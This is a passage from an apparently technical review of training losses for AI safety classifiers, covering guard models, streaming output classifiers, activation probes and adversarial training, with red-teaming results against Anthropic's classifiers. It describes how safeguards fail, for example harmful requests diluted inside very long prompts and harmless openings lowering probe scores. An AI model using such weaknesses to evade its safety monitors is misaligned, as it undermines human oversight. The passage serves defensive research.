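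The network takes two queries and predicts whether they are both normal or both attacks, as opposed to one of each. Its loss weights cross-entropy on that prediction by 0.65 and a supervised contrastive term by 0.35. Half of the mismatched pairs in training consist of a query and the same query with an attack prefix, which forces the network to rely on the prefix instead of the topic. To classify a new query, the detector compares it with four normal ones and takes a majority vote, counting ties as normal.

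Zhang and colleagues tested it on four sets of questions, each with a matching set of attacked versions. Its F1 was at least 0.99 on all four. The first version of Prompt Guard flagged nearly everything, and Llama Guard did no better than chance, but neither was built to detect this attack. A detector that flags text to which a language model assigns low probability missed every prefix written in fluent English.

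For the ablation, Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier on single queries. It did as well as the full model on questions like those in training, but its F1 fell to 0.70 on MMLU, a set of exam questions, and to 0.67 on school mathematics problems, because it flagged more than 85% of the normal queries there. The ablation removes the pairs, the four reference queries and the contrastive term together, so it doesn't show how much of the drop comes from losing the contrastive term. A version that kept the pairs and set the contrastive weight to zero would isolate that effect.

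### Harmful texts that have little in common

When every two harmful texts are treated as a positive pair, a contrastive loss pulls together the representations of texts on unrelated subjects. A request for a nerve agent and a racist insult, for example, may share only the label. Cross-entropy trains the model to put both on the harmful side of a boundary, but a contrastive loss also trains it to place them close to each other.

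The difference shows up when the nerve agent request lies at 60 degrees on a circle, the insult at −60 degrees and a benign question at 180 degrees. A vertical line through the centre separates the harmful texts from the benign one, so a linear classifier can make its likelihood loss arbitrarily small. But the angle between any two points is 120 degrees, so the harmful texts are no more similar to each other than to the benign question. The supervised contrastive loss for either harmful text is 0.69 at any temperature, and the CoSENT loss is 1.10. Training on either loss will keep moving the two harmful texts together, possibly through superficial features they happen to share, such as the style of the dataset they came from.

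The evidence on how much this matters is mixed. Pham and colleagues tried a loss that pulls every text towards a single prototype for its label. Average F1 was 49.6, compared with 55.7 for cross-entropy alone. Giving each case its own prototype raised average F1 to 65.6. They conclude that one prototype per label is too coarse because unsafe cases involve such different harms and tools.

Qiu and Li tried the opposite correction, and it made the results worse. After the first round of training, they grouped the harmful texts into clusters and continued training with texts from different harmful clusters as mismatched pairs. The clusters became much more distinct from each other, but harmful texts became less distinct from benign ones. The AUC of the prototype method fell from 0.986 to 0.961 on WildGuardMix and from 0.877 to 0.833 on BeaverTails. Logistic regression on the same embeddings lost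 only about 0.01 on each. Results on TomGibbs were mixed.

These findings are compatible because Qiu and Li tested on the same kinds of text they trained on, where superficial features still work, while Pham and colleagues tested on new formats, where such features are more likely to fail. Qiu and Li also used an algorithm to form their clusters, which may not match real kinds of harm. A developer who has topic labels could avoid both problems by excluding pairs of harmful texts on different topics from the contrastive loss.

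### Preferring one written verdict to another

A guard model that reasons before its verdict can produce a correct output and a wrong one for the same text. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains on such pairs. It compares the model with a frozen copy of itself from before this stage, called the reference. If $y^+$ is the correct output and $y^-$ the wrong one for an input $x$, the loss is

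$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ are the probabilities under the trained model and the reference, and $\beta$ controls how far the model may move from the reference. This is likelihood loss applied to the gap between two changes in log-probability. Because only the gap counts, the loss can fall while both outputs become less likely. Changes of +30 and −10 give the same loss as changes of −10 and −50.

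For a guard that writes only a verdict, DPO reduces to something familiar. The log-probability of the correct word minus that of the wrong word is the signed margin $m$, so the loss becomes

$$\log\left(1+e^{-\beta(m - m_{\text{ref}})}\right),$$

where $m_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference's margin on the same text. At the start of training $m$ equals $m_{\text{ref}}$ everywhere, so every text has the same gradient, whereas likelihood loss gives badly misclassified texts a much larger one. A developer who wants DPO to concentrate on mistakes must therefore select or weight the examples.

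DPO also moves the scores away from true probabilities. For a text with a 70% chance of being harmful, the best score is the reference's score plus $0.847/\beta$. With $\beta = 0.01$, the increase is 85, which amounts to complete certainty. Short training stops far earlier but still pushes scores towards extremes.

Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), which Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced in 2024, does without pairs. Each output needs only a mark of good or bad. Let $r$ be the change in an output's log-probability relative to the reference, and let $z_0$ be the average change over the model's own outputs. The loss is

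$$L_{\text{KTO}} = \begin{cases} \lambda_G\,\sigma(-\beta(r - z_0)) & \text{for a good output} \\ \lambda_B\,\sigma(\beta(r - z_0)) & \text{for a bad output,} \end{cases}$$

where $\lambda_G$ and $\lambda_B$ are weights. This is the sigmoid error again, with an output's change in log-probability as the margin. It is bounded, so an output with the wrong mark can do only limited damage.

### GuardReasoner and its hard examples

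In *GuardReasoner*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained guard models of three sizes in two stages. They first had GPT-4o write reasoning for about 127,000 labelled examples and fine-tuned the models on it with likelihood loss. They then sampled several outputs from the fine-tuned model for each training example and kept the examples whose outputs included both correct and wrong verdicts. They paired one correct output with one wrong output from each of these examples for DPO.

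GuardReasoner-VL instead kept the examples that the guard got wrong every time. GuardReasoner can't form pairs from such examples because they have no correct output to prefer. This excludes the hardest texts, but also any mislabelled text whose label the guard consistently contradicts.

Each pair has the weight

$$1 + \text{Norm}(k_{\text{wrong}} - k_{\text{correct}}),$$

where the $k$ terms count wrong and correct outputs and the function Norm rescales the difference to lie between −0.2 and 0.2. The hardest pair therefore counts at most 1.5 times as much as the easiest. To find more hard examples, Liu, Gao and colleagues also sampled outputs from three other models, each trained on part of the data. This gave between 14,000 and 23,000 pairs, depending on the size of the model.

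The table gives the average F1 over three tasks, which are detecting harmful prompts, harmful replies and refusals.

| Stage | 1B | 3B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 74.7 | 72.7 | 67.5 |
| Supervised training with reasoning | 81.0 | 81.9 | 83.3 |
| DPO on the model's own hard examples | 81.5 | 82.2 | 83.6 |
| DPO with examples from other models too | 82.0 | 82.6 | 84.0 |

Supervised training with reasoning produced most of the improvement over training on labels alone, but the labels-only baseline is weak. The 8B version reached 78.9 when trained on only one of the four datasets. In Na's matched comparison, reasoning did not improve F1.

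The whole DPO stage added between 0.7 and 1.0 points. For the smallest model, the gain came from better refusal detection. That model's F1 rose on harmful replies but fell from 78.6 to 77.2 on harmful prompts, so its average over the two harm tasks didn't change.

More varied hard examples account for roughly half or more of this small gain. Adding examples from other models, without changing the loss, raised F1 by about 0.45 points at every model size. The remaining 0.2 to 0.5 points are the combined effect of the change of loss, the choice of hard examples and two more passes of training. Liu, Gao and colleagues also kept likelihood loss in the DPO stage, with a weight of 2, to stop the model from degenerating. A fair test would compare DPO with continued supervised training on the correct outputs for the same hard examples, but their ablation does not include this comparison. Harder data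 is therefore the better-supported explanation, and the contribution of the loss remains unproven.

Errors in the test labels also affect scores by much more than the gain. Three annotators who could see the guard's explanations relabelled a sample of the examples it had apparently got wrong, and the 8B model's F1 on prompts rose from 81.1 to 89.9. Checking only the guard's apparent mistakes exaggerates the rise, but a difference of 0.7 points on these benchmarks still means little.

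### Supervised tuning compared with preference tuning

In *Refining Input Guardrails*, Kazemi Rad, Nghiem and colleagues (2025) compared the two stages on four older open models with 7 to 47 billion parameters. They used only 400 training examples, half of them malicious prompts or jailbreaks, and about 6,800 test examples. Each example had an acceptable explanation with a verdict and a rejected one. They fine-tuned every model on the acceptable explanations, then continued with DPO or KTO.

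Supervised tuning gave by far the largest improvement, raising F1 by as much as 227% and the share of attacks caught by as much as 344% over the untuned models. Part of this improvement came from learning the answer format. The system couldn't parse 16.8% of the untuned Llama 3 8B's answers, compared with 0.3% after supervised tuning and DPO.

DPO and KTO then added marginal gains. KTO had a slightly higher F1 and caught slightly more attacks than DPO on every model except Llama 3 8B, the best model overall. With DPO, Llama 3 8B had an F1 of 96.1, caught 93.3% of attacks and flagged 0.8% of benign prompts. It flagged 1.6% with KTO and 0.1% before any tuning. The benign prompts were synthetic everyday questions chosen to be clearly different from attacks, so false alarms would probably be more common on real traffic.

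Kazemi Rad and colleagues suspect that preference tuning would help more with a larger or more varied set of rejected answers for each prompt. Adding hard examples from other models improved GuardReasoner at every model size, which is consistent with this.

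## Losses for classifiers that read text as it is generated

Chat services usually display a reply while the model is still writing it, so a safety classifier that waits for the last word can only flag text the user has already read. A streaming classifier scores the reply after every token and stops it as soon as a score passes the threshold. Unlike SafeDream, which decides between conversation turns, a streaming classifier may have to decide in the middle of a sentence.

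The training labels don't match the task of judging text as it is generated, because each label covers a whole exchange (the user's prompt and the model's reply). If a reply opens with two paragraphs of school chemistry and then explains how to make a toxin, the label "harmful" also applies to the school chemistry.

If the classifier gives a harmful passage a low score at one token, it can still stop the reply at the next, but a false alarm ends a benign reply and no later score can undo it. Long replies carry a greater risk of false alarms because the classifier scores more tokens. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025), which describes classifiers that Anthropic built to protect its Claude models, reports an average reply of 607 tokens in a sample of real traffic. If false alarms occurred independently at each token, limiting them to 0.1% of benign replies of that length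 would allow only about one per 600,000 tokens. Neighbouring scores are correlated, so the real requirement is looser, but it is still much stricter than for a classifier that gives one score per reply.

### Why a harmless opening drifts towards 0.5

Suppose two training exchanges share the same harmless opening. One goes on to give dangerous instructions and the other stays harmless. Plain cross-entropy compares the score at every token with the label of the whole exchange. If the classifier gives the opening a probability of harm $p$, the two exchanges together contribute

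$$-\log p - \log(1-p)$$

at each token of the opening. This sum is lowest at $p = 0.5$, so training pushes the classifier towards 0.5 on text that contains nothing harmful. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Anthropic's follow-up paper of January 2026, uses this argument to justify a different loss.

The value of 0.5 is the true probability in the training data, because half of the exchanges with this opening turn harmful. A classifier with unlimited data and capacity could use such probabilities safely. If half the exchanges are harmful and the classifier gives the true probability at every token, Ville's inequality, a standard result in probability, implies that at most about one benign exchange in a thousand ever reaches a probability of 0.999, however long it runs. A developer could therefore set the threshold at 0.999.

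The problem arises when the classifier can't express the true probabilities. A linear probe applies the same weights to every token. To give harmless openings a score near zero and other harmless text a very negative one, the probe has to use features that distinguish the two, which leaves less capacity for features that indicate harm. Harmless text can also dominate the loss on a harmful exchange. If the harm begins after token 400 of a 500-token reply, four-fifths of the terms in the loss push up scores on harmless text.

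A developer could avoid this by labelling individual tokens, as was done for HaloGuard 2.0, but someone then has to find where the harm begins in every harmful training reply. Anthropic instead kept the labels for whole exchanges and changed the loss.

### The cumulative maximum

The output classifier of Sharma and colleagues is a fine-tuned language model that reads only the reply. A value head, which is a linear layer, turns the model's internal vector at each token into a score $z_t$. For a reply of $T$ tokens with the label $y$, the training loss is

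$$L = \lambda L_{\text{next}} + \sum_{t=1}^{T} L_{\text{BCE}}(y,\, p_t),$$

where $p_t$ is the predicted probability, after $t$ tokens, that the full reply is harmful, and $L_{\text{BCE}}$ is likelihood loss for two classes. The term $L_{\text{next}}$ is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token. It acts as a regulariser, and $\lambda$ sets its weight.

The simplest choice is $p_t = \sigma(z_t)$. Every token then has its own gradient, which makes training stable. The alternative is the cumulative maximum,

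$$p_t = \max_{k \le t} \sigma(z_k),$$

which matches how the system works in use, where a reply that the classifier has stopped stays stopped.

Suppose a benign reply has scores of −2, 3 and 0 at three successive tokens. With the direct choice, the losses are 0.13, 3.05 and 0.69, and their mean is 1.29. The cumulative maximum replaces the last score with 3, so the last loss becomes 3.05 and the mean rises to 2.07. If the same reply is harmful, the cumulative maximum lowers the mean from 0.96 to 0.74, because a low score after a high one no longer raises the loss.

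The cumulative maximum solves only part of the problem with shared openings. Suppose the opening lasts 10 tokens and the benign reply continues for 30 more. In the benign reply, the opening's probability $p$ carries forward and counts at all 40 tokens. In the harmful reply, high scores take over once the harm begins, so $p$ counts at only 10. The best value minimises

$$-10\log p - 40\log(1-p),$$

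which gives $p = 0.2$. This is lower than 0.5, and it falls further as the benign continuation gets longer, but training still pushes the harmless opening above zero risk.

The cumulative maximum is also harder to optimise, because the gradient at each position reaches only the highest-scoring token so far. Early in training, that token is more or less arbitrary. Sharma and colleagues therefore change gradually from one choice to the other:

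$$p_t = (1-\omega)\,\sigma(z_t) + \omega \max_{k \le t} \sigma(z_k).$$

The weight $\omega$ rises linearly from 0 to 1 over the first three-quarters of training. They report that the cumulative maximum improved performance and that the gradual change kept training stable. They present this as practical experience and acknowledge that they did not test all their advice in controlled experiments.

Sharma and colleagues also trained classifiers to give the verdict by predicting the next word, as guard models do, and these outperformed the ones with a value head. The difference was larger for prompt classifiers than for reply classifiers. They used next-word prediction for prompts but kept the value head for replies, despite its weaker performance, because it made streaming simpler to implement.

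### The softmax-weighted loss

*Constitutional Classifiers++* trains linear probes and changes the plain per-token loss in two ways. One change is to average the scores over a sliding window of $M$ tokens:

$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=0}^{M-1} z_{t-k}.$$

The main experiments use $M = 16$. If one token scores 10 and the other fifteen in the window score −3, the average is only −2.2, so an isolated spike doesn't raise an alarm. Averaging also delays detection slightly. When a reply changes from tokens that score −3 to tokens that score 3, the average becomes positive at the ninth harmful token. In deployment, the system replaces the window with an exponential moving average, which requires storing one number instead of the last 16 scores.

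The other change is to weight each token's loss by how harmful the probe considers the text at that point:

$$L = \sum_t w_t\, L_{\text{BCE}}(y,\, \sigma(\bar z_t)), \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{k} e^{\bar z_{k}/\tau}}.$$

The experiments use a temperature of $\tau = 1$. As $\tau$ approaches zero, the loss depends only on the highest-scoring position, and as $\tau$ grows, the loss approaches the plain average.

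The table shows an exchange with smoothed scores of −2, 0 and 3. The last two columns give the size of the gradient on each score when the exchange is harmful, treating the weights as constants.

| Smoothed score | Weight | Loss if benign | Loss if harmful | Gradient, plain mean | Gradient, softmax-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.006 | 0.127 | 2.127 | 0.294 | 0.006 |
| 0 | 0.047 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.167 | 0.024 |
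| 3 | 0.946 | 3.049 | 0.049 | 0.016 | 0.045 |

If the exchange is benign, the weighted loss is 2.92, compared with a plain mean of 1.29, because almost all the weight falls on the false alarm. If the exchange is harmful, the weighted loss is 0.09, compared with a plain mean of 0.96. In that case, the plain mean penalizes the token with logit −2 most, though that token may well belong to a harmless opening. The weighted loss gives it almost no weight, so the probe can score the opening low with almost no penalty.

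This works only if the weighting is one-sided. If the weights depended on the score's absolute value, the token at −2 would receive a weight of 0.26, and the loss on the harmful exchange would be 0.61. About nine-tenths of that loss would come from the opening.

A harmful exchange that the probe misses completely still strongly influences training. With scores of −6, −5 and −4, the weighted loss is 4.4 and the gradients add up to 0.99, close to the maximum. Smoothed errors such as the sigmoid have almost no gradient on a miss that bad. However, most of the gradient goes to the highest-scoring passage, whether or not it contains the harm. Plain cross-entropy also helps at the start of training, when all the scores are near zero and the weights are nearly equal, because the probe learns from every token before the loss begins to concentrate on a few.

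### What the ablations found

*Constitutional Classifiers++* tests these choices on a probe that reads every layer of Claude Sonnet 4. The test set contains about 7,000 exchanges in which red-teamers, people Anthropic paid to attack its safeguards, tried to obtain information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. None of these red-teamers contributed to the training data. Each probe used the threshold at which it refused 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations.

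In the main comparison, the most attacks succeeded against the probe with neither smoothing nor softmax weighting. Adding either one helped, and adding both worked best. Using both also worked better than the cumulative maximum and its annealed form. Performance improved as the window grew to about 16 tokens and then declined.

This is one of the few controlled comparisons in which a different loss improved a safety classifier at a strict false-alarm rate. The variants read the same protected model, and their thresholds allowed the same refusal rate. The evidence is clearer for softmax weighting than for smoothing, because smoothing changes the probe's input as well as its loss. Averaging a linear probe's scores gives the same result as scoring the average of its activation vectors.

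The comparison covers only linear probes, which have little capacity, and doesn't show whether a fine-tuned language model would gain as much. It used a fixed set of attacks, each at most 20,000 tokens long. An attack counted as stopped if the probe flagged it at any point, even after some harmful text had appeared, so the attack success rates may be too low.

About 1.4% of attacks succeeded against the probe that read activations from all layers, and every probe that read fewer layers did worse. Training on more than a quarter of the available exchanges brought no improvement. Using probabilities from a larger classifier as labels, instead of the original data's labels, made little difference.

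### Weighting the scores instead of the losses

A developer who needs only one verdict for a finished text can apply similar weights to the token scores themselves. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) compare several ways of combining token scores, including a softmax probe, which averages the scores and gives higher ones more weight. The developer then computes an ordinary loss once per text, from the combined score.

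With the weights from the table, scores of −2, 0 and 3 combine to 2.83. The likelihood loss is 2.88 if the text is benign and 0.06 if it is harmful, close to the 2.92 and 0.09 of the softmax-weighted loss. The softmax probe is trained only to produce a good combined score for the whole text, whereas the weighted loss evaluates each position as a possible place to stop. *Constitutional Classifiers++* acknowledges the close relationship but doesn't compare the two experimentally.

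McKenzie and colleagues trained their probes on synthetic examples to detect conversations in which a mistake could cause serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. This is a broader task than detecting jailbreaks. The softmax probe, a plain average and an attention probe, which learns separately how much weight to give each token, all performed well. A probe that used only the last token did poorly, and probes that took a maximum did relatively well only on a set of medical transcripts. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that averages work better because the stakes of a conversation often depend on the whole context.

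Their probes had an average AUC above 0.91. But at a false-alarm rate of 1%, the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes conversations, compared with 55% for the best language model they tested. They therefore recommend probes as a first filter. They also found that placing a harmless request before a harmful one could lower the attention probe's score, which is a bigger problem for long inputs.

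### Long inputs

Suppose a harmful request of 100 tokens sits inside a prompt of 900,000 tokens. The request's tokens score 5 and all the others score −2. The plain average is −2.00 to two decimal places. A softmax-weighted average with a temperature of 1 is −1.24, because each harmless token has little weight but there are so many of them. The maximum is 5, which makes the request easy to detect. But in a harmless prompt of the same length, the maximum is the highest of 900,000 scores, so one token that looks suspicious can cause a false positive.

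Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, avoid the dilution without changing the loss. They train a linear probe with cross-entropy on the average activation of each prompt. When they use the probe, they score every token and take the highest value of a moving average of the scores. On held-out prompts about biological weapons, the probe that averaged the whole prompt did worse than the smallest separate classifier they tested. A probe trained the same way but used with the moving average did better than a classifier more than three times the size of the smallest one. They did not test either probe against adaptive attacks.

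Kramár and colleagues tested similar methods on much longer prompts, and varied how their cyberattack probes combined information from different tokens. Most of the probes were trained only on short prompts, but the long benign prompts in the test averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

| Probe | Attacks missed, long prompts | False alarms, long prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, average of all tokens | 99.13% | 0.5% |
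| Linear, highest moving average | 1.73% | 13.55% |
| Attention | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Attention, highest average in a rolling window | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.76% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts too | 1.34% | 1.17% |

MultiMax replaces the attention probe's weighted averages with maxima, one for each of 10 sets of learned weights. A version with 20 sets missed no long attacks but flagged 82% of the benign long prompts. The rolling-window probe averages within each group of 10 consecutive tokens and takes the highest average. This smooths out isolated spikes, as the sliding window in Anthropic's loss does, but still detects a short harmful passage.

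Training on long prompts worked about as well as the rolling window, but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. Every row of the table uses the same loss, yet changing how a probe combines its scores cut the miss rate on long prompts from 99% to below 4%, a larger effect than any change of loss has shown on a safety classifier. Kramár and colleagues studied only prompts, so their results don't show how these probes would perform while a reply is being generated.

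### From scores to refusals

None of these losses includes a target for the false-alarm rate, so developers still have to set that rate through the threshold. Sharma and colleagues tried combinations of thresholds for their prompt and reply classifiers, and chose the one that caught the most jailbreaks within three limits on false alarms. The classifiers could add at most 0.5 percentage points to the false-alarm rate of the model alone on multi-turn WildChat conversations, and at most 5 points on OR-Bench. On single-turn WildChat conversations, the false-alarm rate could not exceed 5%.

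Kramár and colleagues minimise a weighted error in which the false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic has 10 times the weight of the miss rate, and 25 times the weight of the false-alarm rate on harmless security questions that resemble attacks. Because these weights apply to error rates rather than individual texts, a developer could not calculate a threshold directly from them.

Refusal rates in Anthropic's systems fell sharply, but the usual comparison exaggerates the improvement because the systems covered different topics. The first system that Sharma and colleagues gave to red-teamers refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, because they had set its thresholds for robustness. A later system raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points (about 19 of 5,000 sampled conversations), but it covered only chemical weapons. When they applied the improved methods to the broader set of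 weapons topics that the first system covered, the false-alarm rate was about 1.74%.

Most of the improvements that Sharma and colleagues list are changes to the data and thresholds. They generated training examples from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden topics, and greatly expanded the list of permitted ones. Leaving out the examples generated from permitted topics made the classifiers much less robust at the same false-alarm limits. More training data and more varied rewordings of it also helped. The later system had a low average refusal rate but still flagged 26% of the chemistry questions in GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

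The final system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* flagged 0.05% of production traffic during a month-long trial, down from 0.38% for the older design. The softmax-weighted loss doesn't explain this drop, because Anthropic's reimplementation of the older design refused 0.073%, and two intermediate systems without probes refused less than 0.04%.

A streaming classifier also has to stop harmful replies early enough. Sharma and colleagues checked this on 10,000 replies to jailbreak attempts, of which their system blocked 96.7%. They took each reply that the output classifier caught, cut it off at the token where the classifier's score first crossed the threshold, and used a language model to judge whether the text up to that point was already harmful. The text was already harmful in 117 cases, or 1.17% of all the attempts.

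### Red-teaming and the role of the loss

To test its classifiers against adaptive attacks, Anthropic offered rewards for universal jailbreaks, methods that work on most harmful questions in a field. About 183 people attacked the first system, for an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours. None of their reports contained answers to all ten target questions with even half the detail an unprotected model gave. On a random sample of the red-team prompts, Sharma and colleagues found that attacks succeeded 14% of the time against the model's own safety training, 2% with the prompt classifier added, and 0.5% with the streaming output classifier added as well. The output classifier therefore stopped about three-quarters of the attacks that got past the prompt classifier, although this doesn't show how much its loss function contributed.

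*Constitutional Classifiers++* compares four later tests. It counts a high-risk vulnerability when one jailbreak method obtains answers to more than five of eight questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives. It reports compute use relative to the older design.

| System | Vulnerabilities | Red-team queries | Refusals | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
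| One classifier that reads both | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The classifier in the second row was trained on prompts, with no special training for streaming. Anthropic ran it on the exchange as the reply was generated. Its vulnerability rate was still less than half that of the older design, probably because it could interpret the reply in light of the prompt. If the difference is real, it came from a change of architecture and didn't require a new loss.

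Only the system in the last row uses the softmax-weighted loss. Its probe reads every exchange and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a fine-tuned language model, and the system combines the two scores with weights of 0.55 and 0.45. Red-teamers spent about 1,736 hours on this system and found one high-risk vulnerability, but no method that got answers to all eight questions. At the older design's rate, 198,000 queries would have produced about 3.7 vulnerabilities, so finding one is encouraging but could be partly luck. Anthropic also changed some of the questions and rewards between tests.

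Part of the system's robustness comes from combining the probe with the language model. On the fixed set of attacks, the pair did much better than either classifier alone, and better than a pair of fine-tuned language models. The probe's scores were less correlated with the language model's than the two language models' scores were with each other, which suggests that the probe makes different mistakes. The loss's clearest benefit is that it saves compute. It made a probe that uses almost no compute accurate enough to screen all the traffic, so the language model has to run on only a small share of it.

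## Training on adversarial inputs

Red-teamers look for inputs that a finished classifier scores wrongly. Adversarial training makes the same search part of training. For each example, the developer looks for a rewriting that the current classifier handles badly and computes the loss on that version. The quantity to minimise is the adversarial risk, which is the expected loss on the worst permitted rewriting of each text:

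$$R_{\text{adv}} = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\max_{x' \in A(x)} L\bigl(y\,s(x')\bigr)\Bigr].$$

Here $A(x)$ is the set of permitted rewritings of the text $x$ (including $x$ itself), $s(x')$ is the classifier's score for a rewriting $x'$, and $L$ is any loss on the signed margin. Replacing $L$ with the count of errors gives the adversarial error, which counts a text as an error if the classifier misclassifies at least one of its permitted rewritings.

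Suppose a harmful prompt has three permitted versions with signed margins of 3, 1 and −2, which give likelihood losses of 0.049, 0.313 and 2.127. Ordinary training on the first version uses a loss of 0.049, and training on all three uses their average, 0.830. Adversarial training uses the largest loss, 2.127, because an attacker who can choose will send the third version.

### The linear case

For a linear classifier, the inner maximum has an exact formula. Let the score be $s(x) = w\cdot x + b$, and let the attacker add any vector $\delta$ of length at most $\varepsilon$ to the feature vector. The signed margin becomes

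$$y\,\bigl(w\cdot(x+\delta) + b\bigr) = m + y\,w\cdot\delta.$$

The added term is lowest when $\delta$ has length $\varepsilon$ and points directly towards the wrong side of the boundary, where it equals $-\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert$. The worst margin is therefore $m - \varepsilon\lVert w\rVert$, and the adversarial likelihood loss is

$$\log\bigl(1 + e^{-(m - \varepsilon\lVert w\rVert)}\bigr).$$

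If a text has a margin of 2 and the classifier's weights have length 3, an attack of size 0.5 lowers the margin by 1.5, to 0.5, and raises the loss from 0.127 to 0.474.

This resembles the additive margin described earlier, but the amount subtracted grows with the weights, so scaling them up helps only with texts that the attacker can't push across the boundary. The text above lies at a distance of 2/3 from the boundary, which is more than the 0.5 that the attacker can move it, and doubling the weights raises its worst margin to 1. A text with a margin of 1 lies at a distance of only 1/3, and its worst margin is −0.5. Doubling the weights lowers that to −1, even though the ordinary likelihood loss would fall.

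For hinge loss, the adversarial version is $\max(0,\, 1 - m + \varepsilon\lVert w\rVert)$. *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification* (Bao, Scott and Sugiyama, 2020) recounts an earlier proof that training on this worst case is equivalent to training a support vector machine with its usual penalty on the length of the weight vector. A developer who uses that penalty is therefore already doing a simple form of adversarial training.

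The formula treats harmful and benign text alike, but in moderation, disguised text is mostly harmful. If attackers change only harmful text, the false-alarm rate at a given threshold doesn't change, and the system catches a disguised attack only if the original scored more than $\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert$ above the threshold.

### When the changes are to words

The distance between vectors poorly describes what an attacker can do to a text. Changing the single word "prevent" to "cause" in a question about fires may reverse the correct verdict, while translating the question replaces every word without changing the verdict. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, therefore describe finding a meaningful and tractable neighbourhood around a text as an open problem.

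Measuring distance between activations instead of words helps only partly. A ball around a prompt's activation vector contains many points that no text would produce, so training against all of them wastes capacity. The ball may also leave out rewritings whose activations are far from the original prompt's.

For text, the permitted set is better defined as all rewritings that keep the original request. Nobody can list that set or use calculus to find the rewriting with the highest loss, so a developer has to generate candidates, usually with a language model, and check that each one still makes the same request. The highest loss found is only a lower bound on the true adversarial loss, so a low training loss may mean that the classifier is robust or that the search was weak.

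### Which losses are consistent under attack?

Even with a perfect search, minimising an adversarial surrogate may not minimise the adversarial error. Every convex loss with a negative slope at zero margin is consistent for ordinary error, but Meunier, Ettedgui and colleagues (2022) proved in *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification* that no convex loss, including likelihood loss and hinge loss, is consistent for adversarial error in general.

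The problem comes from texts that are equally likely to be harmful or benign. Suppose a classifier gives such a text and its rewritings scores that alternate between 0.001 and −0.001. An attacker can rewrite a harmful text to get a negative score and a benign one to get a positive score, so the classifier is always wrong. A classifier that flagged every version would be wrong only half the time. Yet the alternating classifier's adversarial likelihood loss is 0.6936, and the lowest possible value is 0.6931. With scores even closer to zero, training can get arbitrarily close to the lowest loss while the error stays at 100%.

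To prevent this, a loss function has to assign a high loss to scores near zero. The table gives the average loss over the two labels of such a text when all its versions have the same score. A loss shifted by 1 equals the original loss at a margin 1 lower.

| Loss | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood loss | 0.693 | 1.549 |
| Hinge loss | 1 | 2 |
| Sigmoid error | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Ramp loss | 1 | 1 |
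| Sigmoid error, shifted by 1 | 0.731 | 0.551 |
| Ramp loss, shifted by 1 | 2 | 1 |

When both labels are equally likely, the average likelihood loss is lowest at a score of zero, and the average hinge loss is no lower anywhere else. The averages for plain sigmoid error and ramp loss are the same at every score. Of these losses, only the shifted sigmoid and shifted ramp have a lower average away from zero. Meunier and colleagues showed that shifted losses of this kind meet a consistency condition at a single point, but they could not prove full consistency. *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification* (Frank and Niles-Weed, 2023) gives a full criterion for continuous losses that never rise with the margin and fall towards zero. Such a loss is consistent under attack exactly when some score has a lower average loss than a score of zero, so the shifted sigmoid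 and shifted ramp both qualify. The paper also proves a bound on the error for one ramp-type loss, which falls from 1 at a margin of zero to 0 at a chosen positive margin.

Plain sigmoid error and ramp loss are unaffected by random label noise in the table because they are symmetric. A developer who shifts them to gain consistency under attack breaks that symmetry and loses the exact guarantee against such noise.

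### How often consistency fails

These results concern all possible data, but convex losses do well on many particular distributions. Meunier and colleagues show that if the two classes are so far apart that some classifier withstands every permitted attack, any loss consistent for ordinary errors is also consistent under attack. *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses* (2021) also gives positive results under similar assumptions, but warns that many commonly used losses have no guarantee without them.

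*Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (Frank, 2024) covers overlapping classes. For data spread smoothly over a space of vectors, convex losses are consistent under attack exactly when the best classifier against the attack is essentially unique. Suppose benign and harmful texts each have a single feature with a bell-shaped distribution of the same width, centred at −1 for one class and 1 for the other. If the attacker can shift the feature by less than 1, there is one best boundary, and training with likelihood loss leads to it. If the attacker can shift it by 1 or more, flagging everything and flagging nothing are equally good, so the guarantee fails, though no classifier is of much use in that case. Frank also cites an example in which uniqueness fails for attacks of any size, even though the best classifier without an attack is unique. *Adversarial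 Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* nevertheless describes failures on smoothly distributed data as "rather atypical".

Clear labels also help. For linear classifiers with weights of length 1, Bao and colleagues find that hinge loss passes the single-point test if every text's probability of harm differs from 50% by at least some fixed amount, however small. For likelihood loss, the required gap depends on the size of the attack. If the attack has size 0.1, no text may have a probability of harm between about 47.5% and 52.5%.

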